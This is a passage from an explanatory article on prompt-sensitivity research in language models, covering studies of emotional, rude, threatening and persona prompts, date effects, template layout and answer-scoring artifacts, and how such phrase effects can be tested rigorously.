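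The reported scores are probably a little too high as well, because Yang and colleagues list the phrase with the highest test score for each pair of models. If twenty phrases each had a long-run accuracy of 78% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 80% on this test by luck. All the phrases are tested on the same problems, so their errors aren't fully independent and the real inflation would be smaller.

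The differences between phrases are many times the standard error, so luck can't explain all of them. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, although it combines two phrases that did better. Wording clearly had a large effect on this base model, but one that would have been hard to predict from what the words mean. With the instruction-tuned model, some of the phrases ranked differently and the scores varied less. Its scores in the first four rows spanned 9 points, compared with 38 for PaLM 2-L.

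### Emotional appeals, tips and threats

In 2023, Cheng Li and colleagues reported that sentences such as "This is very important to my career" gave a relative improvement of 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. A relative improvement divides the gain by the starting score, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 100%. They had tried eleven emotional sentences, and Vaugrante and colleagues found that the 115% figure used the best one in each case. In the same data, the average relative improvement across all eleven was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the benchmarks. In their own test, Vaugrante and colleagues measured an increase of 1%, which was well within chance.

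Offering models money or threatening them did no better in another Wharton report from August 2025. Meincke and colleagues found no meaningful effect on average accuracy in most cases. On individual questions, however, some phrases raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on one and lowered it by as much on another, with no way to predict which would happen. A user who tries a phrase on one question and sees a better answer can easily conclude that the phrase works in general.

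### Rude and polite prompts

In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported in *Mind Your Tone* that GPT-4o answered questions more accurately when the user was rude. They put polite or insulting sentences in front of 50 multiple-choice questions and ran each version ten times. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

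A four-point difference on 50 questions is two questions. The paper still reports a p-value that rounds to 0.0, because its test compares the ten runs with one another. This test can show that GPT-4o would score about the same if someone reran these 50 questions, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions. If rudeness turned two answers from wrong to right and changed no others, a test that counts questions would give a p-value of 0.5.

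The run-by-run scores in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) show how different the two kinds of error are. GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times after flattery, with a mean of 88.63%. The runs had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so by that measure the mean is accurate to about 0.14. With a new sample of 570 questions, the score would typically move by 1.3 points, nine times as much. (Very polite prompts averaged 88.47%.)

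Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated their experiment on a larger scale in a second paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone*. On the 50-question set, GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones, so the advantage of rudeness had almost disappeared. They also drew 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs.

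| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Rudeness made no difference for GPT-4o. The paper reports several of the small differences for Gemini 2.5 Flash as statistically significant, but those p-values again come from comparing runs.

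The large drops are unlikely to be chance. Flash Lite gave practically the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar used McNemar's test to compare its answers under different prompts question by question. Flattery lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points and threats by 6.7, both far more than chance would explain. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points under threats, about 4.5 standard errors even without pairing the answers by question. Both models are small, and the large models' accuracy hardly changed.

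It isn't clear what caused the drops. The flattering and threatening sentences were much longer than the polite ones, and there was no neutral text of the same length. The prompt also demanded a single letter as the answer. If GPT-5-nano sometimes responded to the death threat instead of the question, a program that looks for a letter would mark the reply wrong even if the model knew the answer.

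Other studies also found that polite wording improves accuracy little and that abusive wording can lower it. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout in six subjects. The models tended to score higher with neutral and very polite prompts than with very rude ones, but the differences were significant only in a few humanities tasks, mainly in philosophy and professional law. The effects shrank further when the researchers pooled the subjects. *Toxic HallucinAItions*, later retitled *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), tested three levels of toxic language on five models and three benchmarks. Toxic wording consistently lowered accuracy, while polite wording had small and inconsistent effects. The experiment also included random changes of wording for comparison, which Dobariya and Kumar's experiment lacks.

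### Expert personas

The advice to tell a model that it's an expert goes back partly to a 2023 paper by Benfeng Xu and colleagues. They had a model answer questions with and without a description of a suitable expert, and the answers given with the description were judged better in 48.5% of comparisons. The comparisons were of overall quality, which includes tone and detail. Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy and found an average gain of 1%, with a p-value of 0.21.

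Wharton's December 2025 report on personas reached a similar conclusion on harder questions. Savir Basil and colleagues tested several models on GPQA Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered it.

This asymmetry fits the inference account. An instruction-tuned model already answers like a well-informed assistant, so the word "expert" adds little evidence about who is speaking, while "toddler" is strong evidence of a speaker who would get the physics wrong. A persona can still be useful for style, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

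In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as very uneducated. Vaugrante and colleagues put a biography of either a very educated or a very uneducated user before each question. Accuracy fell by about 1% in both cases, and the two differed by 0.1%. Someone who had tested only the uneducated user might have attributed the drop to the lack of education, when it could have been noise or the effect of adding any biography.

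The same study partly replicated the results for one technique. Repeating the whole question significantly improved the performance of both Llama 3 models but not of GPT-3.5, for which the original researchers had also reported gains.

### A month in the system prompt

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through OpenAI's API with two system prompts, one with a date in May and one with a date in December. Across 477 answers to each prompt, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with a p-value below 0.00000023.

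The difference is about 5%. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* noted at the time that the hypothesis wasn't proven. Ian Arawjo, a researcher who studies tools for testing prompts, soon said he couldn't reproduce the result with about 80 answers per month.

That failure is only weak evidence against the effect. Lynch's p-value implies that the two means were about a third of a standard deviation apart. If the true difference was that large, a test with 80 answers per month would still fail to reach significance about 44% of the time.

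Lynch's own test has a different weakness. All 954 answers respond to one programming task, and the test compares only two months. Any change in the prompt may alter the average length slightly, and with enough samples even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If "March" and "October" also differ by 5%, winter holidays don't explain the effect. A better test would use all twelve months and a few hundred tasks, and check whether answers are shorter in the months when people take time off.

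### Layout, and how programs score answers

Even changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning can appear to have large effects on performance. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the layout of few-shot prompts, such as the spacing, capitalization and punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by 76 points between the best and worst layouts. That was the extreme case, and the median difference across their tasks was about 7.5 points.

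Such a gap may mean that the model answers worse, or that the scoring program can no longer find the answer. Pushkin and colleagues found an example of the second. They gave Qwen2.5 one worked example from GSM8K, in which the solution ends with four hash signs and a number. A program that searched for the hash signs scored the model at 3.0%, because it had not copied them. When the researchers instead asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, it scored 86.9%.

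Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to layout and phrasing arises like this. They ran seven models with twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the labels of the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. By that method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible with twelve templates and such a small deviation, so it is presumably a slip for 1.7.)

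The scoring method also affected which model looked best. The rankings of the four open models on this benchmark had an average correlation between templates of 0.30 when the usual method scored the answers and 0.92 when the judge did. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard program already recognised different ways of writing the same formula, and results were stable with either method.

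These comparisons use the same models and templates, so they are good evidence that scoring exaggerated the effect in those models. They don't prove that scoring caused the 76-point difference in Sclar's study, because Hua and colleagues tested newer, instruction-tuned models. A model that continues a few-shot prompt may well use the layout to infer what kind of text it is continuing.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while many individual answers change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though it ran at temperature 0. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair for the average, but the phrasing may still determine whether someone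 who asks a single hard question gets a right answer.

### Small cues that were supposed to change people

Psychologists can reliably prime people to recognise a word slightly faster, but they also claimed that single words could change behaviour. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 30 students, who rearranged scrambled sentences. Some of the students' sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", and those students then took about a second longer than the others to walk down a corridor.

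In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 participants, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words had no effect on walking speed. In a second experiment, participants who had seen the words walked more slowly only when Doyen's team had led the experimenters to expect it. The experimenters' expectations were apparently part of the cause. Several other large effects of small cues on behaviour also failed to replicate.

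These studies share weaknesses with the studies of models, especially small samples and measurements that depended on who or what did the scoring. But researchers can settle a dispute about a model far more easily. They can run it thousands of times at little cost, and they can give it the same question with and without the cue, because nothing from the first attempt carries over to a new conversation. They can't retest a person who has unscrambled the sentences as if that person had never seen them.

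When experiments are easy to run, false positives are also easier to produce. Yang and colleagues' program could try 850 phrases in one search, whereas nobody could test that many sets of scrambled sentences on groups of students. Extra runs reduce only one kind of error, as the 50 questions about rudeness show. Companies also change and withdraw their models, and repeating an experiment after that tests a different model.

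The word "Florida" may have had no influence at all on how students walked, but a word in a prompt enters the computation of every later token. Its effect is therefore unlikely to be exactly zero, and a large enough sample will nearly always detect something. The important result is the size of the effect compared with that of other words.

### Testing a phrase properly

To test "take a deep breath" today, someone could start with a fixed set of perhaps 2,000 questions that weren't used to choose the phrase, and try every prompt on all of them.

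The test needs to include several paraphrases as well as the original phrase, such as "pause for a moment" and "breathe in slowly". If they all improve performance, the meaning probably matters, but if only the original does, the effect depends on its exact wording and may not appear in the next version of the model.

The test also needs unrelated phrases with the same number of tokens, such as "take a green towel", in the same position. Kojima and colleagues used a sentence about a restaurant as such a control. Controls matter because an unrelated word can also work, as "thing" did in the one-word prompts for OLMo. If the towel phrase raises accuracy as much as "take a deep breath" does, the improvement isn't due to calm.

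The same prompts should then be run on several models from different companies, including small models and reasoning models. GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano both come from OpenAI, yet threats lowered one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 11.

Finally, the researchers should publish every output and every phrase they tried, including phrases that had no effect. Other people could then compare the prompts question by question, rescore the answers with a better program, and correct for the number of phrases tried. For GPT-5-nano, they could count how many replies to a death threat contained no answer letter.
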